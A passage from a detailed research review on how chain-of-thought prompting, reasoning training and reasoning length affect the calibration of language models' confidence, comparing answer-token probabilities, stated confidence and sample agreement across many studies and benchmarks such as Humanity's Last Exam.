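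Confidence rose even when the reasoning did not help. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, accuracy barely changed and often fell, but the probability assigned to wrong answers rose considerably. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The trace wrongly listed all four as symptoms, including a slow heartbeat. The model then chose the slow heartbeat, which is correct, with a probability about 10 points higher than when it answered directly. Its confidence rose even though, unlike the models in the swap experiments, it did not take its answer from the trace's argument.

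Results from text studies vary. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts using seven detectors, which are scores meant to flag false output. In one set of results on PopQA and one on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, the chain-of-thought prompt lowered the calibration error of five detectors and raised that of the other two. Such detectors include perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model, not the probability that it is correct. The results are therefore weak evidence about answer-token probability, but they are a reason not to expect chain-of-thought prompting to affect every confidence score in the same way.

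### Questions about images

The widest comparison covers vision-language models, which take an image and a text question as input. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith tested four instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B) on four datasets each. MathVista contains mathematics problems with figures, MMMU-Pro has expert-level exam questions, and OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge. The task in Oxford-IIIT Pet is to identify the breed of a cat or dog, and the researchers included it because reasoning should help little there.

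They computed three kinds of confidence for each pair: the answer-token probability, the probability of "yes" when the model was shown its answer and asked whether it was confident in it, and the agreement rate over ten samples. The table averages their ECE figures, in percentage points, over the sixteen pairs.

| Confidence measure | Direct answers | With reasoning | Pairs improved | Pairs worsened |
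|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 25 | 32 | 3 | 13 |
| Probability of "yes" | 34 | 33 | 10 | 6 |
| Agreement rate | 34 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

The best measure therefore depends on the prompt. When the models answered directly, the answer-token probability had the lowest ECE of the three in 13 of the 16 pairs. When they reasoned, agreement had the lowest in 13 and tied for lowest in another. An average ECE of 24 points is still poor, and on MMMU-Pro agreement overstated accuracy by a wide margin in every model.

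Changes in accuracy do not explain why chain-of-thought prompting worsened the calibration of token probabilities. In the clearest case, InternVL3 on MathVista, ECE rose from 4.7 to 20.0 points while accuracy fell only from 63.7 to 62.6 per cent. Accuracy rose in nine of the sixteen pairs, which should have lowered ECE, but ECE still worsened in six of those nine. All three improvements in ECE came where accuracy had risen by at least four points.

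Higher accuracy does not explain the calibration gains for agreement either. On OK-VQA, reasoning lowered the majority-vote accuracy of all four models by 2 to 8 points, yet the ECE of agreement fell in all four. The drops in ECE were small, about two points or less in three of the models, but lower accuracy would tend to raise ECE.

The researchers mainly measured how well confidence ranked answers, using the prediction rejection ratio, which describes how much error a user avoids by discarding the least confident answers first. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is as good as possible, and 0 means it is no better than random. The ratio is largely independent of accuracy. With reasoning, the ratio for answer-token probability fell in all sixteen pairs. The ratio for agreement rose in twelve pairs and fell in the four that used pet photographs. In those four, reasoning made agreement better calibrated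 but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why one measure gets worse and the other better

When a model answers directly, there is no reasoning trace to condition on, so the answer-token probability p(a|x) is the marginal probability of the answer. Agreement among sampled answers estimates the same probability by counting, so in principle the two should be nearly equal.

In these tests, agreement was the worse calibrated of the two for direct answers in all sixteen pairs. The sampling settings probably contributed. For the larger Qwen model, the software drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80 per cent of the probability, so an answer whose first token had more than 80 per cent probability would have appeared in every sample. The share of the most common answer in a sample of ten is also biased upward, which inflates agreement further.

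When the model reasons before answering, its uncertainty moves from the answer token into the reasoning trace. This raises the answer's token probability but lowers agreement across the ten traces, because they can diverge at many points.

Gemma 3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro stayed at about 19 per cent with reasoning, so changes in its ECE reflect changes in confidence. Adding ECE to accuracy, as for the Qwen3 models in the swap experiments, suggests that reasoning raised its mean answer-token probability from 77 to 87 per cent and lowered its mean agreement from 94 to 75 per cent.

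Lower agreement among a model's answers improves calibration only if agreement was too high to begin with. It was far too high in the instruction-tuned vision-language models. Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were already calibrated, so a similar drop in agreement probably made them underconfident. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration.

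Welch, Konuk and Smith tested the role of the reasoning trace with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the trace contained the model's final answer, they replaced every occurrence of that answer with a blank marker and recomputed the answer's probability. Accuracy could not change because the answer was fixed. The prediction rejection ratio of the token probability was 0.50 for direct answers, 0.14 after reasoning and 0.48 after reasoning with the answer blanked out. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it from 0.14 to only 0.21.

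Most of the lost ranking quality therefore came from the answer already being in the text. The test is harder to interpret on mathematics, where blanking random tokens did substantial damage, perhaps because it broke up the calculation. The test also measures ranking, not ECE, so it doesn't show how much of the excess confidence disappears.

Across models and datasets, the answer-token probability was also higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Agreement was almost unrelated to the number of mentions. Longer traces had lower confidence, so length does not explain the higher probabilities.

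### Asking the model how sure it is

Researchers can sometimes use token probabilities to measure the calibration of generative models, since Fu and colleagues could read them for GPT-4o. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that researchers must use stated confidence because token likelihoods are not directly accessible in deployment.

In early evidence, reasoning made little difference to stated confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for an answer and then, in a second message, for the probability that the answer was correct. In one version, the model explained its thinking before answering, and the explanation remained in the context when it gave the probability. The ECE on three sets of factual questions was as follows, in percentage points.

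| Procedure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then probability | 13.1 | 34.0 | 43.1 |
| Explanation and answer, then probability | 11.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Four possible answers, then a probability for each | 5.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting does not improve stated confidence. Asking for an explanation lowered ECE by one or two points, and placing the reasoning just before the probability did not consistently help. However, their prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation, and their questions tested recall, which requires little reasoning. They named reasoning-heavy questions as an open problem.

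Listing four candidate answers helped much more than giving a one-sentence explanation. An explanation leads to a single answer, whereas a list makes the model compare that answer with alternatives before stating its confidence. This reading fits a later finding in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) that ordinary models express their confidence better when examples in the prompt guide them towards slow thinking, such as trying alternative approaches and backtracking. The kind of reasoning may therefore matter more for stated confidence than whether the model reasons at all.

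The "yes" probabilities in the vision-language study also belong here, although they are token probabilities and not numbers that the model writes. The confidence question repeated the answer but not the original trace, and in the reasoning condition the model also reasoned about its confidence before replying. With reasoning, ECE improved in ten pairs and worsened in six. In 13 of the 16 pairs, it moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, as the change in accuracy alone would predict. ECE worsened for all four models on OK-VQA, where reasoning lowered accuracy. Much of the apparent effect of reasoning on ECE may therefore come from changes in the answers.

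### Results by confidence measure

The table below compares direct answers with answers after chain-of-thought prompting in each study. The results given earlier for Ding include no separate ECE for this comparison, so Ding's figures are the gap between mean agreement and the vote's accuracy.

| Measure | Study | Models | Effect of chain-of-thought prompting on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA 30B | Hurt on three of four datasets, but the prompts also added worked examples |
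| Answer-token probability | Fu and colleagues | Seven chat models | Hurt in five, and in all seven where the answer stayed the same |
| Answer-token probability | *The Cost of Reasoning* | Four vision-language models | Hurt in 13 of 16 pairs |
| Stated confidence | *Just Ask for Calibration* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Little change |
| Stated confidence | Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary chat models | Helped when examples guided the model to slow thinking |
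| Probability of "yes" | *The Cost of Reasoning* | Four vision-language models | Helped in 10 of 16 pairs, mostly in line with accuracy |
| Agreement rate | *The Cost of Reasoning* | Four vision-language models | Helped in all 16 pairs |
| Agreement rate | Nakkiran and colleagues | Qwen3 base models | Hurt, through underconfidence |
| Agreement rate | Ding | GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA | Helped: the gap fell from 28 to 21 points, almost entirely because accuracy rose |

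## Comparisons of reasoning-trained models with ordinary chat models

Reasoning-trained models write longer traces than prompted chat models, and often use them to check a result, try another approach or retract an earlier step. To see how this affects calibration, researchers give both kinds of model the same questions and compare their stated confidence.

Stated confidence is the natural measure for reasoning models because the answer-token probability is usually close to 1 after a long trace. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a score based on token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for every ordinary model, but stated confidence did better in four of seven tests of reasoning models. However, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted whether a model would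 later commit to its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### Six reasoning models and their chat counterparts

Yoon and colleagues paired six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models in each pair share their size and most of their pretraining, but their later training may differ in more than reasoning. The Qwen3 pair is one set of weights with reasoning switched on or off.

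The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions on which reasoning barely changes accuracy. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Every model received the same prompt, which was to reason to an answer, assess its confidence and choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers added a sentence to the end of their reasoning traces, which made them do so.

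The researchers counted 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset in which the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than its chat counterpart. The table shows the results on NonambigQA, with the chat model's figure first in each cell and ECE in percentage points.

| Chat model and reasoning model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
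| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill | 51.7 → 49.1 | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5, OR1-Preview | 51.7 → 47.0 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 0.303 → 0.247 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5, QwQ | 51.7 → 53.5 | 29.7 → 22.6 | 0.303 → 0.250 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 64.0 → 57.0 | 24.6 → 20.9 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 51.1 → 45.2 | 30.2 → 28.8 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
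| Qwen3 without and with reasoning | 51.1 → 53.5 | 40.3 → 22.6 | 0.403 → 0.250 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

Higher accuracy cannot explain these gains in calibration, since four of the six reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts. They were better calibrated because their confidence was lower. Mean confidence, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, is about 81 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 69 per cent for R1-Distill.

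On the multiple-choice sets, reasoning usually raised accuracy as well, so part of the lower ECE there comes from better answers. But the chat model GLM-4 and the reasoning model GLM-Z1 both got 40.2 per cent of the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions right, and GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE, at 32.7 points against 46.0. No model of either kind had an AUROC above 0.6 on that set, however, so even the better-calibrated models' confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

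The published tables support a slightly lower count than 33. R1-Distill's ECE on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions was 10.5 points against 9.4 for Qwen2.5, an exception the researchers did not count. The main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning are also identical to the last digit on all six datasets, which is probably a copying error. But Qwen3 also had a lower ECE with reasoning on TriviaQA when the models chose a phrase with no probability attached (7.9 points, against 16.9 without reasoning).

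Other settings weakened the advantage. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead of choosing a confidence class, the reasoning model had higher ECE on NonambigQA in three of four pairs, though its AUROC was still higher in every pair. When the researchers sampled R1-Distill at its recommended temperature of 0.6 instead of taking the most likely token each time, its ECE stayed well below Qwen2.5's, but its AUROC was no longer higher.

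### Confidence at successive points in the trace

Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at every 10 per cent of its tokens, from 0 to 100, to find out where the gain in calibration arises. At each cut they had the model stop reasoning and give an answer and a confidence. They used only the two factual datasets, where accuracy changes little when reasoning stops early, so that a change in calibration would mostly reflect a change in confidence.

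In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill answered "Cleisthenes" at every cut. Its confidence rose once the trace included the fact that he had created the council, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

Across questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily over the course of their traces. GLM-Z1's ECE on TriviaQA fell by about 1.6 points with each further tenth of the trace. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier score was lowest before they had reasoned at all. This comparison links better calibration to later positions within a model's own trace, which is different from testing what happens when a model is made to reason for longer. The next section covers those tests, including findings that deeper reasoning can raise overconfidence.

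The researchers then edited R1-Distill's finished traces to see which parts mattered. In one version, they removed the passage in which the model assesses its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 deleted or rephrased expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that support the final answer. The model then stated its confidence again.

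| Trace given to R1-Distill | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 19.5 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 6.3 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 18.7 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 10.9 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 26.2 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 16.1 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 34.1 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
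| No trace | 15.0 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 35.9 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

Accuracy hardly changed across the four versions that kept a trace, so the edits changed the model's confidence but mostly not its answers. Removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most, raising ECE to about the level seen with no trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the calibration gains come from exploring and revising.

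However, that edit removes the model's doubts and alternatives as well as the structure of its reasoning. In a published example, it cuts a trace of several paragraphs about the Order of the Elephant, a Danish honour, to four sentences, dropping every "I'm not entirely sure" and the other countries the model had considered. A reader given only the arguments for an answer will tend to believe it. The experiment is good evidence that the model bases its stated confidence on the doubts written in its trace, but it does not separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of hedging.

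More surprisingly, removing only the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers. The researchers attribute the better ranking to the model now using almost only two confidence levels, 95 and 65 per cent, which they say favours AUROC. But AUROC counts ties as half, so merging levels raises it only if the finer distinctions had ranked answers worse than chance. It seems more likely that the hedges added noise about which answers were right, even though they kept the average confidence down.

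If these habits of reasoning improve calibration, a chat model that copies them should improve too. The researchers put three of R1-Distill's traces on TriviaQA questions into the prompts of three chat models, and all three models improved on every measure on both factual datasets. GLM-4's ECE fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points on TriviaQA and from 33.8 to 12.6 on NonambigQA. Its baseline in this test used a two-message version of the prompt, which worked poorly for it. The gain is still large compared with its ECE under the ordinary prompt, which was 8.4 on TriviaQA and 24.6 on NonambigQA. With the traces, GLM-4 was as well calibrated as GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA and better calibrated on NonambigQA. EXAONE-3.5 also caught up with its reasoning counterpart, but Qwen2.5 closed less than half of the gap to R1-Distill. Chat models can therefore get much of the benefit without further training, at least on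 questions similar to those in the examples.

### Eleven models from five developers

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared better-known models: five that their developers market as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six chat models. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan. On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote brief reasoning, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 where necessary and used the chosen option's probability as the model's confidence.

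Asking a model for its confidence in every option makes it divide a fixed total among them, so higher confidence in one option means lower confidence in the rest. Even so, across all six question sets, confidence averaged 88 per cent and accuracy 79 per cent.

In LifeEval, the most original of the six sets, the model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. With no answer options to choose from, it guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true chance, so the researchers can check each confidence against a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. On average, the models put the chance of being within one year at 34.2 per cent, when it was 9.6 per cent, and the chance of being within twenty years at 80.5 per cent, when it was 92.0 per cent. Psychologists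 call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

The table averages the published results for each group of models, in percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Question set | Accuracy: reasoning / chat | ECE: reasoning / chat | Confidence minus accuracy: reasoning / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75 / 45 | 19 / 40 | +11 / +37 |
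| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52 / 52 | 15 / 20 | +14 / +19 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85 / 80 | 10 / 12 | +8 / +12 |
| LifeEval | 54 / 53 | 4 / 15 | −1 / +14 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 97 / 95 | 6 / 7 | −6 / −4 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 97 / 92 | 14 / 16 | −13 / −12 |

The reasoning models had a lower average ECE on all six sets, but the difference was large only on LSAT-AR and LifeEval, and both of those results need qualifying.

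On LSAT-AR, the labels "reasoning" and "chat" fit the models poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chat group, solved 96.5 per cent of the puzzles, as many as o3, whereas the two Claude Sonnet models in the reasoning group solved 42 and 45 per cent. Calibration error was lower in the more accurate models, whatever their label. The four models that solved nearly all the puzzles had ECEs of 1 to 15 points, and the seven that solved fewer than half had ECEs of 32 to 57. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.

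On LifeEval, accuracy was nearly equal, so the gap of 11 points reflects better-calibrated confidence. Reasoning may not have produced it, however, because some models may have remembered the life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in 71.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1 per cent of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's. When Michael and colleagues kept only responses with no sign of this, those three models had between 35 and 45 questions left, too few for a firm estimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had 692, with an ECE of 3.7 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o on 706.

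The group averages also mix models of different sizes, dates and developers. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer match, since DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. R1 had the lower ECE on five of the six sets. On the reading questions, both were right about 94 or 95 per cent of the time, but average confidence was 73 per cent for V3 and 87 per cent for R1, so ECE fell from 24 points to 10. In the 32-billion-parameter models, by contrast, reasoning improved calibration by lowering confidence. These results suggest that reasoning can make stated confidence respond better to difficulty. That would also fit the LifeEval result, where overconfidence grew with difficulty much more slowly in the reasoning group than in the chat group.

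Individual models can depart from this pattern. HaluEval presents each answer as the model's own earlier reply, and about half of these answers are false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 95.7 per cent and had the highest ECE of the eleven models, at 45 points. The average confidence for o3 was 53.8 per cent, and its ECE was the lowest, at 2 points.

### Published figures for models released in 2026

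Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers publish little on calibration. The main public source is Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that Scale compiled with the Center for AI Safety. Models give an answer and a confidence, and Scale reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it is at least as large as ECE with the same bins.

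The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results by model as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier copy lists those as of 18 February. The last column of the table gives each model's error rate, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have if it were always certain of its answers.

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
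| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark | 1 May 2026 | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 18 February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 May 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly as badly calibrated as if it had given 100% confidence on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro was similarly accurate but much better calibrated.

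Accuracy has improved more than calibration. In August 2025, the most accurate entry in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 25.3 per cent and a calibration error of 50 points. By autumn 2026, the leader had an accuracy of 54.8 per cent and a calibration error of 39 points. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate. The newer leader was closer to that limit than the older one, because the error rate had fallen by about 30 points and the calibration error by only 11. Better calibration is possible at this level, since the second most accurate entry had an accuracy of 46.5 per cent and a calibration error of 20 points, the lowest in the table.

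These numbers overstate the overconfidence a user would meet on ordinary questions. Scale accepted only questions that had defeated several leading models, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on questions that difficult. Some answer keys are also wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's makers partly replicated this finding. When a faulty key marks a confident model's correct answer as wrong, the model's measured error increases.

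Some of the newest models have no calibration figure. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, but does not give its calibration error. For HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released the same month, Scale Labs' October overview gives only accuracy, including 53.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

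## Experiments that vary the length of the reasoning

Chat models and reasoning-trained models differ in more than how long they reason, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. Researchers instead run one model on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. They vary the amount by changing the provider's effort setting or token budget, forcing the model to continue when it would otherwise stop, or asking in the prompt for a shorter or longer explanation.

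### Three levels of effort

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The models often stated more than 85 per cent, even when they were wrong. Calibration suffered little on two older question sets, where the models were right over 90 per cent of the time. On SimpleQA, which contains only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, no model reached 40 per cent accuracy and calibration was poor.

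The researchers could control the amount of reasoning only in o3-mini and Claude. They used o3-mini's low, medium and high settings and set token budgets for Claude that were meant to match. Averaged over the two models, going from low to high effort on GPQA raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered ECE by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

Confidence probably increased on both sets. If the figures for GPQA are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence on GPQA rose by about 5 points. Calibration improved because accuracy rose by twice as much.

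Mei and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", although their averages over all the question sets show better calibration at higher effort. The conclusion rests largely on SimpleQA and on a separate analysis of questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on the latter questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort.

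A model's confidence can rise on questions it always gets wrong without its calibration getting worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, gets 50 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. At high effort it gets the same 50 right plus 20 more, and gives every answer 0.7. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the 30 questions it always gets wrong has risen from 0.5 to 0.7.

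The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence, because it covers both right and wrong answers and accuracy hardly changed. The reliability diagrams for all the question sets also support the conclusion, because at higher effort more answers had a confidence between 90 and 95 per cent and a smaller share of those answers were correct.

### A second pass over the trace

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can correct its confidence by rereading its reasoning. In a new session, the model received the question along with the first trace and answer, which were described as another model's work. It could not change the answer, only state its confidence that the answer was correct. The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked neutrally for a confidence, the second asked the model to identify flaws before giving one, and the third repeated the second but left out the confidence stated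 in the first session.

In one example, o3-mini answered with 75 per cent confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year is 1969. When asked for flaws, the model wrote that its dates were guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered its confidence to 20 per cent.

Averaged over o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, the neutral prompt slightly increased ECE and both flaw-finding prompts reduced it, with the largest reduction on SimpleQA. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 90 and 95 per cent nearly doubled. Claude had answered one chemistry question wrongly with 90 per cent confidence. Under every prompt, it found no significant flaws in that answer and raised its confidence to 95 per cent.

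Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left open whether a model judges a long argument more critically when it seems to be someone else's. In the test with the neutral prompt, attributing the trace to another model did not reduce overconfidence. However, the prompt also showed the earlier confidence, which may have moved the new confidence closer to it.

Asking for flaws may also lower confidence whether or not there are any. Most answers on SimpleQA are wrong, so even a uniform reduction in confidence would improve ECE there. On the easier StrategyQA, the flaw-finding prompt that omitted the earlier confidence made ECE worse, as a uniform reduction might. Mei and colleagues report ECE and the largest error in any bin, but not AUROC, which would show whether the second pass lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

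### Forcing a long trace on simple questions

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used R1-Distill, one of the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested. They asked it 270 open-ended questions, of which 126 required only recalling a fact and 134 were mathematical. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut the trace off at a fixed number of tokens. If the model tried to stop earlier, they added "Wait," and let it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence.

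For comparison, they sampled ten short answers per question without reasoning and computed the semantic entropy, which is the entropy over the answers' different meanings. Together, the ten answers used about as many tokens as one 200-token trace.

| Method | All questions: accuracy (%), AUROC | Factual | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 39, 0.56 | 51, 0.66 | 27, 0.59 |
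| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 55, 0.72 | 53, 0.84 | 56, 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 37, 0.88 | 47, 0.89 | 25, 0.86 |

The clearest result is on factual questions, where reasoning barely changed accuracy but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. With 126 questions, sampling alone gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to semantic entropy.

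Stated confidence became better at ranking answers but remained much too high. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy reached 63 per cent, and the model's mean confidence was about 95 per cent on correct answers and 80 per cent on wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence was therefore about 89 per cent, roughly 26 points above its accuracy. Podolak and Verma do not report ECE, and their claim that calibration improves refers to AUROC.

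They then tested whether the trace contains the information behind the stated confidence. A second model, GPT-4o mini, read a trace of about 3,400 tokens, listed the candidate answers in it and predicted which one R1-Distill would choose. The entropy of this prediction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for R1-Distill's own confidence. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, but it was low when GPT-4o mini had no trace to read.

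This supports the finding of Yoon and colleagues that a model bases its stated confidence on the doubts and alternatives in its trace. But the reader may have had information from outside the trace. The prompt for listing candidates told GPT-4o mini to add the correct answer even if the trace did not mention it. That answer, whether it came from the answer key or from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, could have made the prediction more uncertain when the trace was heading for a wrong answer. The main prompt also told R1-Distill to keep re-evaluating its confidence while reasoning, so a model without that instruction might write fewer doubts in its trace.

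Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and must write out alternatives to discover it. Their results support only the weaker claim that the confidence it states without reasoning is nearly useless. The same model gave the ten short answers without reasoning, and the variation among them predicted errors well. The model's probabilities therefore contained the information even when its stated confidence did not reflect it.

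### The claim of a critical budget

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* makes the strongest claim about length. It proposes that ECE first falls as reasoning corrects surface errors, then rises once the reasoning exceeds a budget that depends on the problem, because confidence keeps growing while accuracy levels off.

They explain this with a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in. The model's first few tokens fix a hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to agree with that hypothesis than to contradict it. Longer traces therefore look more consistent, which raises the model's reported confidence. Accuracy does not change, because it depends only on the first hypothesis. They acknowledge that real models can switch hypotheses partway through a trace.

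The researchers wrote 47 trap questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Llama 3.1 8B answered with four reasoning budgets: no reasoning, two or three sentences, a structured solution, and a full solution with several approaches and checks. It was then asked for its confidence between 0 and 1. Llama 3.3 70B was tested only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about length. Across both models, only 42 per cent of the responses were usable.

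The table gives the published results for the 8B model, with mean confidence worked out from the other figures.

| Budget | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Published ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 95.4 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Light | 73.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 65.3 | 98.9 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Heavy | 73.9 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The published ECE figures do not follow the proposed curve, since ECE is highest at the light budget and lowest at the heavy one. The figures also cannot be right if they describe the same responses as the other columns, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and each figure is far below that gap.

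The gaps between confidence and accuracy are more informative, but they do not show confidence rising faster than accuracy either. The model was already about 95 per cent confident before it reasoned, so its confidence had little room to rise. Overconfidence was worst without reasoning and smallest at the heavy budget. It grew between the light and medium budgets because accuracy fell by 8 points, but with 40 to 50 usable responses per budget, a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and warns that uncertain responses may have been harder to score, which would exaggerate overconfidence. Lock-in remains a plausible explanation for some persistent errors, but this experiment does not show that a critical budget exists.

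The paper also proposes a stopping rule, CABStop, but does not test it. At regular intervals, the system asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and estimates accuracy separately, for example from the share of five fresh continuations that reach the same answer. It stops the reasoning when confidence exceeds estimated accuracy by more than a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 0.10.

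The paper notes that the rule fails when the continuations all share the same mistake, because the estimate is then high as well. The rule also has a problem when the estimate is good. The 8B model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 24 points at every budget, so the rule would usually stop it at the first check, even though more reasoning might correct the answer, and CABStop would return the inflated confidence. Reporting the separate estimate instead would be simpler and better calibrated.

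### Other tests of length

Several other studies find that longer reasoning raises confidence without improving accuracy. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked how confident experts were in each, from low to very high. Larger thinking budgets made the model overrate the experts' confidence more. Because the model was judging the experts' confidence and not whether its own answers were correct, this does not directly support the findings of Mei and colleagues.

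*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example closer to SimpleQA. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" within one trace, and the year was wrong. Wrong answers on SimpleQA also first appeared 17.2 per cent of the way through the trace at high effort, against 45.7 per cent at low effort. The model did not necessarily settle on them after fewer tokens, since the same number of tokens is a smaller share of a longer trace.

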